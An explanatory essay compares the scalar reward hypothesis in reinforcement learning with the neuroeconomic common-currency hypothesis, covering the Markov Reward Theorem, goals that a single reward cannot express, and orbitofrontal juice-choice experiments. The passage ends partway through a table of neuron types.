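# Does Brain Evidence for a Common Currency of Value Support Scalar Reward in AI?

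## What do the scalar reward and common-currency hypotheses claim?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, can learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward. In the standard setup, each reward is a single number, called a scalar, and the agent's whole task is to maximize the sum of the rewards it receives. Some researchers hold that a scalar reward is enough to express any goal.

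Neuroscientists have proposed a similar-looking idea to explain how people and animals choose between things that share no natural unit, such as food and rest, or money and time. In this popular explanation, the brain converts each option into an amount on one internal scale of worth, called a common currency, and picks the larger amount. Other neuroscientists deny that the brain works this way, or accept that it can but doubt that it usually does.

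The common-currency and scalar reward hypotheses are about different numbers, and most of the confusion comes from treating them as the same. Whether brains put unlike goods on one scale does not by itself settle whether machines should have one reward, several rewards, or no stored values at all. How the brain evidence bears on machines would matter for reward specification, in which a designer decides what signal to train an artificial agent on. It would also matter for value learning, which tries to infer from human behaviour or judgements what an AI system should aim at, since people may have no single scale of value to infer.

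### The reinforcement-learning loop

A hypothetical rat is in a corridor five squares long, with a feeder at the left end and a water spout at the right. It starts one square from the spout and three from the feeder. At every step it observes where it is, moves one square left or right, and gets a reward of 3 for the first pellet, 2 for the first drink, or 0 for anything else. The trial ends once the rat has visited both ends.

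The return is the sum of rewards from the present step onwards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, if the rat drinks first, it gets 2 at once and the pellet four steps later, for a return of 2 + 0.9⁴ × 3, or about 3.97. If it eats first, the return is 0.9² × 3 + 0.9⁶ × 2, or about 3.49. Without discounting, both routes have the same return of 5.

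A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "go right first, then turn round" or "go right first four times out of five". In reinforcement learning, value is the expected return from a state or an action under a given policy. Suppose the feeder is empty on half of the trials. Going right first is now worth about 2.98 and going left first about 2.28. For a rat that goes right first four times out of five, the starting square is worth about 2.84. Murphy writes Q for the value of an action in a state, and V for the value of the state itself, which averages Q over the actions the policy might take there.

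The designer had to choose the values 3 for a pellet and 2 for a drink, because nothing about pellets and water fixes the exchange rate between them. The designer could instead have kept the two apart by using a vector reward, which gives the rat a pair of numbers at each step, (1, 0) for a pellet and (0, 1) for a drink. Scalarisation turns the pair into one number by a fixed rule. A weighted sum with weights 3 and 2, for example, gives back the original rewards.

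Where the reward comes from is partly a matter of convention, so we can't say where it is in the brain until we have defined where the agent ends. The study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* give the usual rule that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. This includes the computation of the reward, because that computation defines the task, and an agent that could rewrite it would have no task left. By this rule, the rat's tongue, stomach and blood belong to the environment, and the agent is only whatever part of the rat makes the decisions. A brain circuit that turned low blood sugar into a reward signal would also be part of the environment. The boundary is not entirely firm, though. Murphy has the environment send out the reward in the standard formal model, but also draws an agent that computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with its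 goal.

### Two hypotheses about reward

Richard Sutton, co-author of the best-known textbook on reinforcement learning, formulated the reward hypothesis as the claim that any goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected total of a "received scalar signal", the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) takes his formulation as its starting point. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three implicit assumptions of the field.

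Bowling and colleagues make the hypothesis's loose wording precise by treating a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions on histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A goal can be "well thought of" as reward maximization if there is a reward function and a discount rule such that one policy ranks at least as high as another under the goal exactly when, from some point onwards, its expected sum of rewards is at least as large. Under this definition, the hypothesis holds for exactly those goals whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. Murphy also says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

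"Received" is also ambiguous, and Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the subjective case, the agent can work out the reward from its own observations, as a rat might from the taste of a pellet. In the objective case, an outside observer, typically a designer, supplies the number, and the goal is the designer's.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is a different claim. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as means by which an agent gets as much reward as possible from its surroundings. They suggested that an agent in a rich enough world would acquire perception, language, social intelligence, generalisation, imitation and other abilities because these help it to collect reward. Their examples were a squirrel, whose reward might be survival time or the avoidance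 of pain, and a kitchen robot, whose reward might be healthy eating by its user.

That wording leaves open whether the reward is one number or several, but elsewhere Silver and colleagues specify one. They call reward "a special scalar observation" and argue that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) checked this point in *Scalar reward is not enough* before criticizing the hypothesis.

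The reward hypothesis is about which goals a scalar reward can express, and the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about which abilities arise from pursuing one. Someone can accept either and reject the other. Vamplew and colleagues come close to accepting only the second. They hold that some goals have no scalar form, such as a lexicographic ordering in which safety takes absolute priority over food, so that no amount of food would make up for any loss of safety. But they grant that maximising a scalar would be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge, to imitate, and even to develop a language, though not one with the full complexity of human language. Conversely, every goal might be expressible as a reward even if real learning systems that pursued rewards never became very intelligent.

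Bowling and colleagues point out that if one accepts both the reward hypothesis and John McCarthy's account of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", then solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI. McCarthy's account is a large additional assumption that the reward hypothesis does not supply.

### The common-currency hypothesis

*Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* summarises the common-currency hypothesis as the claim that choosing requires a centralised neural representation of value, which combines the attributes of a choice into one metric. Hayden and Niv (2021), who criticise the hypothesis in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, say its defenders are committed to a scale that covers effort and delay as well as goods and gives each option a value of its own,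 not merely a rank among the options available. They say the scale must also be cardinal, meaning that it measures how much better one option is than another. A cardinal scale could show that a rat values a pellet as much as a drink and a half, whereas an ordinal scale would show only that it prefers the pellet to a drink.

Economists had the idea first. Hayden and Niv go back to Daniel Bernoulli's treatment, in 1738, of a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2^{n-1}$ dollars if that happens on toss $n$. The chance of its happening on toss $n$ is $1/2^n$, so every possible toss adds half a dollar to the expected winnings and the total is infinite. People will not pay even ten dollars to play. Bernoulli's answer was that they weigh the subjective worth of money, which grows more slowly than the cash does. If worth is the logarithm of the winnings, the game's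 expected worth is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^n} \ln 2^{\,n-1} = \ln 2,$$

the same as two dollars in hand (ignoring whatever the player already owns).

Economists have mostly taken no position on whether anything in the brain corresponds to such a quantity. Milton Friedman compared economic agents to a good billiards player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry, without needing to know any. Neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, have generally treated the quantity as real and looked for it in the brain. *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making* disputes the hypothesis but describes it as dominant in neuroeconomics.

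Discussions of these hypotheses often refer to three parts of the brain. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), on the underside of the frontal lobes just above the eyes, contains neurons whose firing correlates with the value of offered goods, and many researchers think the brain represents that value there. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) overlaps with the OFC and extends up the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Its activity also correlates with value. Midbrain dopamine neurons lie much deeper and release dopamine, a chemical messenger. *A new dual-process theory solves the mystery of dopamine ramps* (Petrova, 2026) associates dopamine with learning. On the usual account, the firing of these neurons reflects how much better or worse an outcome was than expected.

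### Four places where a single number might occur

"One number" in an animal can refer to its evolutionary fitness, the reward that trains it, the prediction error computed from that reward, or the value it compares when it chooses. Showing that one of these is a single number is at best weak evidence that another is.

Fitness is the currency most remote from the animal's own workings. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, separates "ultimate" currencies, which a theorist uses to describe the pattern in an agent's behaviour, from "proximal" ones, which play a part in the process that produces the choice. Fitness is an ultimate currency, as is an economist's utility function when it only summarises someone's choices. Behavioural ecologists need some such scale to compare the costs and benefits of foraging, mating and hiding, and in practice they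 often use a stand-in such as the net rate of energy intake, but this does not show that the animal computes any such quantity. Spurrett gives the example of a giant sea slug, *Pleurobranchaea*, which eats nearly any animal matter it bumps into, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but does not eat its own eggs while laying them. This is plainly good for its fitness, but it happens because a hormone released during laying inhibits movement of the mouth, not because any part of the slug compares the value of a meal with that of its offspring.

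Vamplew and colleagues make the same separation for mammals. They describe evolution as optimising only reproductive fitness, but the organisms it produces need not represent reproduction as a goal. These organisms instead experience hunger, thirst, pain, sexual satisfaction and social contact, and they reproduce as a result of acting on these.

The training reward is the signal that the animal learns to increase. In the corridor example, it is the 3 and the 2. For a real rat, it would have to be some internal response to things such as taste, warmth or a change in blood chemistry. Whether these responses combine into one signal or stay in several channels is an empirical question. The argument from fitness does not settle it, because evolution could have built either.

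A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received, or newly expected, and the reward predicted before. Reinforcement-learning algorithms commonly compute it as

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $s$ is the state the agent has left and $s'$ the state it has reached. Let the rat have had its drink and be one step from the feeder, which is full half of the time. To keep the sums simple, ignore the discount for that last step. The rat predicts 1.5. A pellet gives an error of +1.5 and an empty feeder gives −1.5, and the error then adjusts what the rat has learned. If a light had revealed earlier that the feeder was full, the positive error would have come with the light, and the pellet itself would have brought none. The error is a teaching signal. It can be a single number because the rewards behind it were already on one scale, so finding one does not reveal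 who or what did the adding, or by what weights.

Spurrett calls the value compared at choice a proximal currency, and this is what neuroeconomists usually mean by a common currency. A conventional chess program clearly has one. It generates possible future positions, assigns a number to each, and uses the numbers to pick a move. In animals, a proximal currency more often has to be inferred. Spurrett cites Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, whose rats chose between tasty food rewards and direct electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats treated a combination of the two as worth roughly the sum of its parts, and Shizgal and Conover concluded that the brain must represent both on a "single, common dimension". A common scale would produce orderly choices like these, but orderly behaviour can have other causes, as the sea slug shows.

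### Learning-phase and decision-phase currencies

Chandra Sripada's essay *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* defends the hypothesis by splitting it up, most usefully into a learning phase and a decision phase. Williams (2026) explains this distinction in *Do bots feel bad?*, a paper on whether language models have anything that works like pleasure and pain. A learning-phase currency represents the value of something at the moment of encountering it, and the brain uses it to update stored values or policies. A decision-phase currency guides the choice itself, whether the brain recalls the value from memory or constructs it on the spot. Williams illustrates the learning phase with a dreary restaurant meal that makes the diner less likely to go back, in proportion to how unpleasant it was. In the decision phase, the diner chooses a Mexican restaurant over a ramen place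 because the thought of it feels better.

An animal could have either currency without the other. Pellets and water might produce responses on one scale that directly strengthen or weaken a rat's tendency to turn left or right. The rat would then have a learning-phase currency, but it would have no values to compare when it turned, only tendencies. Choosing without computing the value of each option is called value-free choice, and an animal that chooses this way can still learn from reward. Conversely, someone choosing between two flats from their descriptions might put rent, light and noise on one scale while deciding, with no past reward to learn from.

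Williams also adopts another distinction from Sripada, similar to Spurrett's. Some currencies merely reflect preferences. If an agent's choices are consistent enough, a theorist can describe them as maximising a utility function, whatever the mechanism. Other currencies generate preferences because they are among the causes of the choice, and the neuroeconomists' hypothesis is about a currency of this kind. Sutton's hypothesis is about the kind that reflects preferences. His phrase "can be well thought of" makes a claim about description, much like Friedman's about the billiards player, and a description can be accurate even if no neuron encodes the quantity it refers to.

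Hayden and Niv also warn against confusing economic value with the "value" in reinforcement learning. Economic value is the subjective worth of one good or outcome, inferred from choices. In a reinforcement-learning model, it corresponds to R, the reward, and not to V, the expected sum of all future rewards. In the corridor, the pellet has an R of 3. The empty middle square has an R of 0, but its V can be well above zero because food and water lie ahead. The difference is harder to see in laboratory tasks. If a monkey picks a picture, gets its juice straight away and the model includes no rewards beyond that trial, the expected sum has only one term, so a neuron that tracked V would be hard to tell from one that tracked expected R.

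Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement-learning models presuppose a common currency for reward, because rewards of different kinds must be on one scale to be added into a V. They add that in these models the currency need not have the properties economists expect of value, such as consistency across contexts or transitivity (if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C).

Of the four numbers, the reward hypothesis concerns only the training reward, and the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the same number. Sutton's sentence doesn't require the reward to track fitness, a prediction error to carry it, or the agent to consult a value when it acts. The common-currency hypothesis, in its usual form, is about the value compared at choice. The closest thing in a brain to the reward of reinforcement learning is therefore a currency used during learning, but most of the debate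 over the OFC has not been about that.

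## Which goals can a single reward number express?

Bowling and colleagues proved that a scalar reward can express a goal exactly when the preferences that make up the goal satisfy five axioms. Four come from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when we can describe someone as maximising expected utility. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth to deal with time. Each axiom excludes certain goals, so whether one reward is enough for an agent depends on whether the agent's goals break any of them.

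### Four axioms about gambles

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are conditions on preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Here the outcomes are histories, and a policy in an uncertain world produces a lottery over them, so ranking policies means ranking lotteries.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who can't choose between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, but doesn't think they are equally good, has incomplete preferences.

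Transitivity excludes circular preferences. Suppose a buyer prefers a cheap flat to a quiet one, the quiet flat to a sunny one, and the sunny flat to the cheap one. Giving each flat a single number cannot reproduce these preferences. Human judgements are sometimes circular in this way, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model on them.

Under independence, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a coin flip that gives A on heads to one that gives B on heads, as long as both give the same prize on tails. For example, someone who likes apples better than pears should prefer "apple on heads, nothing on tails" to "pear on heads, nothing on tails".

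Continuity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between getting B for sure and getting A with probability p and C otherwise. These break-even points allow the axioms to yield a cardinal scale rather than only a ranking. For example, someone might be indifferent between a sure £50 and a 60 per cent chance of £100 with nothing otherwise. If we call nothing 0 and £100 1, then £50 is worth 0.6 to this person.

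Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The preferences don't determine the function's zero or unit, so both can be chosen freely, as they were for the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preference ordering it helps to express.

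### From utility to reward

The four axioms give a utility to each whole history. Reinforcement learning also requires that utility to be a sum of the rewards received at each step, and a utility function could easily not be such a sum.

Bowling and colleagues call the missing condition temporal γ-indifference. Let $t$ be a single transition, meaning one action and the observation that comes with it, and let $t \cdot A$ be that transition followed by $A$. For every $t$ there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, whatever $A$ and $B$ are, the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

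$$p\,(t\cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t\cdot B) + (1-p)\,A, \qquad \text{with } p = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}$$

When γ(t) is 1, each side is a fair coin toss. The left side gives either "$t$, then $A$" or just $B$, and the right side gives either "$t$, then $B$" or just $A$. An agent that is indifferent between the two sides doesn't care whether $t$ comes before $A$ or before $B$. When γ(t) is below 1, whatever follows $t$ counts for less, so the outcome that starts with $t$ is made more likely to compensate. Suppose $t$ is a wait that halves the value of everything after it, $A$ is a pellet worth 3 and $B$ is a drink worth 2. The left side gives a two-thirds chance of a delayed pellet and a one-third chance of an immediate drink, worth ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 2, or about 1.67. The right side gives a two-thirds chance of a delayed drink and a one-third chance of an immediate pellet, worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓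 × 3, which is the same. If the wait itself is unpleasant, that doesn't change the comparison, because the wait has a two-thirds chance on both sides.

The main result, the Markov Reward Theorem, is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$, a reward function $r$ and a discount function γ for which

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $h$ is any history, the empty history has a utility of 0, and the agent ranks lotteries by expected $u$. "Markov" means that the reward depends only on the present transition and not on what came before it.

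The proof is short, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem already supplies $u$. Put $h$ for $A$ and the empty history ε for $B$ in the fifth axiom, take the expected utility of both sides and multiply by 1 + γ(t):

$$u(t\cdot h) + \gamma(t)\,u(\varepsilon) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Since $u(\varepsilon)$ is 0, defining $r(t)$ as $u(t)$ gives the equation. Applying it repeatedly to a long history gives the familiar discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount can vary from one transition to another. Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with showing in 2019 that a fixed discount can't capture every preference we might consider rational.

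They also give a procedure for finding the rewards. It ranks the possible transitions from worst to best, then finds the probability at which the designer would consider each one as good as a gamble between the best and the worst. It then does the same for pairs of transitions to get the discounts. A designer who could make all these comparisons consistently could derive the rewards from them instead of inventing them.

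The theorem depends on an interpretation of the hypothesis as well as on the axioms. Bowling and colleagues take preferring one policy to another to mean that, after some point in time, one always prefers the outcomes the first policy has produced so far. Abel and Ho, one of whom co-authored the theorem, call this a natural view but only one of several options.

### Goals without an exchange rate

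*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* uses completeness to argue that scalar reward excludes two kinds of goal that philosophers take seriously. Happiness and justice may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. A walk on the beach and a breakfast may be incommensurable, meaning that no single currency can measure both. A reward function has to give each of these a number, so for any two of them it must rank one higher or treat them as equal.

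Giving two options the same number doesn't capture a person's inability to say which is better. Suppose someone can't decide between the breakfast and the walk, and the breakfast then comes with better coffee. If the two had been exactly equal, the improved breakfast would now be the better option, but the person will often be no nearer to deciding.

Completeness alone rules out only incomparability. A person could rank every walk above every breakfast and still have no common unit for measuring both. Continuity requires break-even points between the two, and those points set an exchange rate. An agent with incomparable goals can still choose between a walk and breakfast, but the exchange rate in its reward function will come from the designer, not from the goals.

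Vamplew and colleagues argue against scalar reward using lexicographic goals, which are complete and transitive but violate continuity. An agent that always puts safety before food prefers being safe and fed to being safe and hungry, and prefers being safe and hungry to being injured and fed. If it is offered a gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes, it would rather be safe and hungry whenever there is any chance of injury, however small. It prefers the gamble only when that chance is zero, so no probability makes it indifferent. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping continuity leads to utilities with several dimensions, so vectors are a natural way to represent such goals.

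In practice, a single reward number can often produce the same choices as an absolute priority. If food is worth at most 10, and any two options that differ in risk of injury differ by at least one in a thousand, then any penalty for injury above 10,000 will make the agent choose as if safety came first. An environment with finer differences in risk would need a larger penalty. It is also unclear how many real goals involve absolute priorities, since people who say that safety comes first still accept a small risk of injury when they cross the road to buy lunch.

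### Weighted sums and other scalars

Silver and colleagues argue that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums can't reach every sensible compromise. For example, an animal might have three foraging routes, which yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) units of food and water per day. With weight $w$ on food and $1-w$ on water, the routes score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no weights favour the third route, even though the animal might die on either of the others.

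The balanced route is on the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved in one respect without losing in another. It lies in a part of the front that curves inwards, and maximising a weighted sum never selects options in such parts. If the animal's utility is instead min(x, y), the smaller of its two yields, the balanced route is the best choice, because it scores 4 and the others score 0.

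Randomising complicates this. If the animal tosses a coin each morning between the two extreme routes, it averages (5, 5), which looks better than (4, 4). Whether it is better depends on whether we apply the utility to each day or to the averages:

| Plan | Equal-weight average | min(x, y) each day, then averaged | min(x, y) of the average yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) every day | 5 | 0 | 0 |
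| (0, 10) every day | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4) every day | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the extremes | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An animal that can't store food or water needs enough every day, so the coin toss is useless to it. An animal with good reserves might do better by tossing the coin.

If the utility applies to each day, a scalar reward can express it. The designer can set the reward to zero until evening and then to min(x, y). The agent maximises the expected sum of this single number in the usual way, provided that it can keep track of how much food and water it has collected. The objection about inward curves therefore applies to fixed weights, and a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

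If the utility applies to the averages, no scalar reward can express the resulting ranking. The two extreme routes tie at 0, so a reward that matched this ranking would give them equal expected totals. A coin toss between them has an expected total halfway between theirs, so it would have to tie with them too, but the utility ranks it above both. The ranking therefore violates independence. Among rules that apply to average totals, only those that rank policies in the same order as some weighted sum satisfy independence.

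### Constraints on averages

Engineers often want this kind of goal. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that drives between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Engineers can specify its task as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises the expected sum of one reward while keeping the expected sums of others above set minimums.

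The test case is an agent that chooses L or R twice. Each of the four possible histories has a total for the main reward, $r_1$, and a total for the constrained reward, $r_2$. We can think of $r_1$ as punctuality and $r_2$ as a safety margin.

| History | Total $r_1$ | Total $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to make the expected $r_1$ as large as possible while keeping the expected $r_2$ at 0 or above. An even gamble between RL and RR averages (0.5, 0), which meets the constraint. A certain LL gives (1, −1), which does not, so the gamble is better. If each option is then mixed half and half with RR, the gamble becomes (0.25, 0.5) and LL becomes (0.5, 0). Both now meet the constraint, and the LL mixture is better because it has a higher expected $r_1$. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the goal violates independence, since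 mixing the same outcome into both options reverses the preference.

The goal also breaks continuity. The published example mistakenly treats RR as forbidden, though the table makes it allowed, but the argument works with LR as the worst option. An even gamble between RL and RR, at (0.5, 0), beats an even gamble between LR and RR, at (0, 0), which beats a certain LR, at (0, −1). If a mixture of the best and worst options includes any chance of LR, its expected $r_2$ is below 0, so it is forbidden and ranks below the middle option.

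Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows a problem with folding a constraint into the reward. An agent starts either on the left, where it can stay or move right, or on the right, where it can only stay. There are two rewards, a main one and a constrained one whose average must not fall below 0. Staying earns 0 in both rewards on the left and 1 in both on the right. Moving earns 1 in the main reward and −1 in the constrained one. For simplicity, only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left 80 per cent of the time, its starts on the right add 0.2 to the average constrained reward. That is just enough to offset moving on a quarter of its starts on the left, so the best policy is to move with probability ¼.

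We can merge the two rewards by adding λ times the constrained reward to the main one. On the left, moving then gives a reward of 1 − λ and staying gives 0. The agent should always move if λ is below 1 and never move if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, all policies are equally good, including those that violate the constraint. So no fixed weight makes the policy the designer wanted the only optimal one.

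Bowling and colleagues think the goal is at fault. In Szepesvári's example, the constraint would never allow an agent that always started on the left to move, so what the agent should do on the left depends on how often it might have started on the right. They propose a weaker axiom, sequential consistency, which says that the best way to continue from a given history doesn't depend on other histories that never happened. Constrained goals violate even this axiom, which Bowling and colleagues find much harder to give up than independence. Their objection seems fair for a single taxi on a single trip, but an operator with a thousand taxis and a legal limit on the fleet's accident rate is in a different position, because the other histories are actually happening to other taxis.

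Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with such constraints, but does not recommend abandoning single-reward methods. An algorithm can keep optimising a weighted sum while quickly adjusting the weights, raising a weight when the agent violates the matching constraint and lowering it otherwise. The learner still receives one number at a time, although no single reward function describes the task.

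### Goals that depend on the rest of the behaviour

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) started from tasks instead of axioms. One kind of task they studied is a set of acceptable policies. A Markov reward expresses such a task if every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one. They found that some of these tasks have no such reward, and gave algorithms for checking whether a given task has one.

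"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an "entailment" counterexample in which the agent alternates between two states with two actions in each, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. For example, a robot might alternate between two rooms and set the lamp to on or off at each visit. The designer wants one lamp on and the other off, but doesn't care which. If $x$ is the total reward the robot gains by choosing "on" instead of "off" in the first room, and $y$ is the gain in the second, then the two acceptable policies score $x$ and $y$ relative to leaving both lamps off, and turning both on scores $x + y$. The acceptable policies beat leaving both off only if $x$ and $y$ are positive, but then turning both on beats the acceptable policies.

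The goal breaks the fifth axiom, which allows an earlier transition to reduce how much the agent cares about what follows, even to nothing, but not to reverse its preferences. Here the preferences do reverse, because "on" is right in the second room after "off" in the first, but wrong after "on". Including the other lamp in the state fixes this, since the reward can then depend on whether the lamps match. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and several co-authors showed in 2022 that this kind of repair works.

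The other counterexample, the "steady-state" case, has two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. A designer might prefer the policy that behaves better in that state, but both produce identical histories, so no reward can rank one above the other. The designer's preference violates none of the five axioms, but it conflicts with the assumption that preferences between policies come from preferences between their outcomes.

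A goal that penalizes risk can also make the best action depend on past rewards. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. Its goal is to maximize average return minus a penalty proportional to variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing whichever amount it didn't receive first always gives a total of 1. The second policy is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but the agent can follow it only if it knows what it received first. If the state includes that information, a scalar reward can make the second policy optimal.

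Adding reward dimensions is another way to deal with the lamps. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) gives a reward of (1, −1) for one action and (0, 0) for the other, with a discount of 0.9, and accepts any policy whose totals are at least 2 and −8. If the first action is "on", then turning both lamps on totals (10, −10) and misses the second minimum. Leaving both off totals (0, 0) and misses the first. Turning one on totals about (5.3, −5.3) or (4.7, −4.7), depending on which one, and meets both. The second total is always the negative of the first, so the two minimums together require a moderate amount of switching on. Maximising a single reward for switching on can favour more switching on or less, but not a moderate amount.

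Miura proved that for any set of deterministic policies, some vector reward with floors can pick out that set, as long as no acceptable policy takes the same actions in the same states equally often as an unacceptable one. The reward may need as many dimensions as there are unacceptable policies, and there could be a great many. Pitis and colleagues proved in 2022 that some multi-objective problems have no scalar equivalent. Bowling and colleagues group this result with Miura's. They accept that vectors can express more goals than scalars, but point out that each of the extra goals violates at least one axiom.

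Vamplew and colleagues are right that vectors are mathematically the general case, since a scalar is a vector of length one. But an agent with a vector reward still needs a rule for trading off the components when they conflict. If the resulting preferences satisfy the five axioms, then by the theorem a scalar could have expressed the same goal, though the vector might still be easier to write down or to learn from.

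### Does irrational behaviour refute the hypothesis?

People regularly violate the axioms, as Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others showed in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that the hypothesis is about how to express goals, which are distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing them. In the December 2026 version of the paper, they include Hayden and Niv's case against economic values in the brain among these objections and answer it the same way.

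The reply is clearly right in many cases. A beginner who plays chess badly still has the goal of winning, and a reward of 1 for a win expresses it. Abel and Ho give another reason to distinguish goals from behaviour. Suppose a rat takes one path to collect a big cheese and a small blue one, and another path to collect the big cheese and a small pink one. The average of the two paths might lead straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, whereas combining the two goals would have the rat collect all three. Experimenters can also test for a goal directly by moving the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat stops going to the old place, that is evidence of a goal and not just a habit.

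The reply needs some such way to identify goals apart from behaviour, because otherwise the hypothesis becomes trivial. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if the goal is just to follow a particular deterministic policy that needs no memory, a reward can always be constructed by giving +1 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 when it doesn't. By this standard, a moth that circles a lamp until it dies is maximising reward. But we would have to know what the moth does before we could write down that reward, and the reward wouldn't explain why the moth does it.

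The reply is weakest against choices between gambles. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Replacing an 89 per cent chance of $1 million with an 89 per cent chance of nothing in both of the first two options produces the second two, so by independence the preference should not change. Ordinary caution doesn't explain the change, because maximizing the expected value of a utility that grows more slowly than money, like Bernoulli's logarithm, satisfies independence.

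These people's preferences are their goal, not a clumsy attempt to pursue one, because Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of lotteries. Perhaps some of them would decide on reflection that they had made a mistake and correct it. But if others understood the argument and kept their preferences, no scalar reward over amounts of money would express what they want. Bowling and colleagues in effect allow for this, since they claim a reward exists only on the presumption that all goals "can be rationally expressed". The theorem holds under that presumption but doesn't show that human goals satisfy the axioms.

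An animal with no economic values in its brain could still have a goal that a scalar reward expresses, and inconsistent choices alone would not rule this out. An animal's refusal to risk any injury, whatever food is offered, would be stronger evidence against a scalar reward. So would the lack of any ranking between some outcomes, even after the animal has had the chance to learn and reflect. A preference for water over food that reverses once the animal has drunk would not be enough, because a scalar reward can depend on how thirsty the animal is.

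## Does the brain compare unlike goods on one scale?

Value-related activity in the OFC and vmPFC occurs for goods as different as juice, money and books, but it is less certain that the brain uses this activity as a single scale for choosing. If it does, two unlike options that the chooser likes equally should produce the same value signal, and changing that signal should change the choice.

Part of the case for a common scale is theoretical. In *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, Sripada calls it the "How else?" argument. People trade off countless goods against each other and revise the exchange rates as they learn, which would be very laborious without a common measure. Comparing 20 kinds of good pair by pair would require 190 exchange rates, but a common scale needs only 20 values. The argument makes a common scale plausible but doesn't show that brains have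 one. Sripada accepts that the hypothesis is empirical and could be false in some areas of psychology.

### Monkeys choosing between juices

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum doubt that the main job of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is to compute value, but in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* (2021) they describe one line of monkey experiments as perhaps the most influential evidence that it is. In the first of these experiments, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons in the central OFC while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts.

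A monkey can't report how much it values a juice, so experimenters infer this from its choices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, explain that experimenters measure value by the rate at which the chooser trades one good for another. Suppose a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice over one or two drops of apple juice, chooses six drops of apple over one of grape, and splits its choices evenly between one of grape and three of apple. If value grows in proportion to amount, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to this monkey, and the experimenters can express the value of every offer in drops of apple juice.

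They found three types of neuron. Offer value cells tracked the value of one of the two juices, whether or not the monkey chose it. Chosen value cells tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. Taste cells had one level of activity when the monkey chose the first juice and another when it chose the second. For the hypothetical monkey, the cells would track these quantities:

| Offer | Choice | Grape offer value | Apple offer value | Chosen value | Taste |
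|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | grape | 3 | 2 | 3 | grape |
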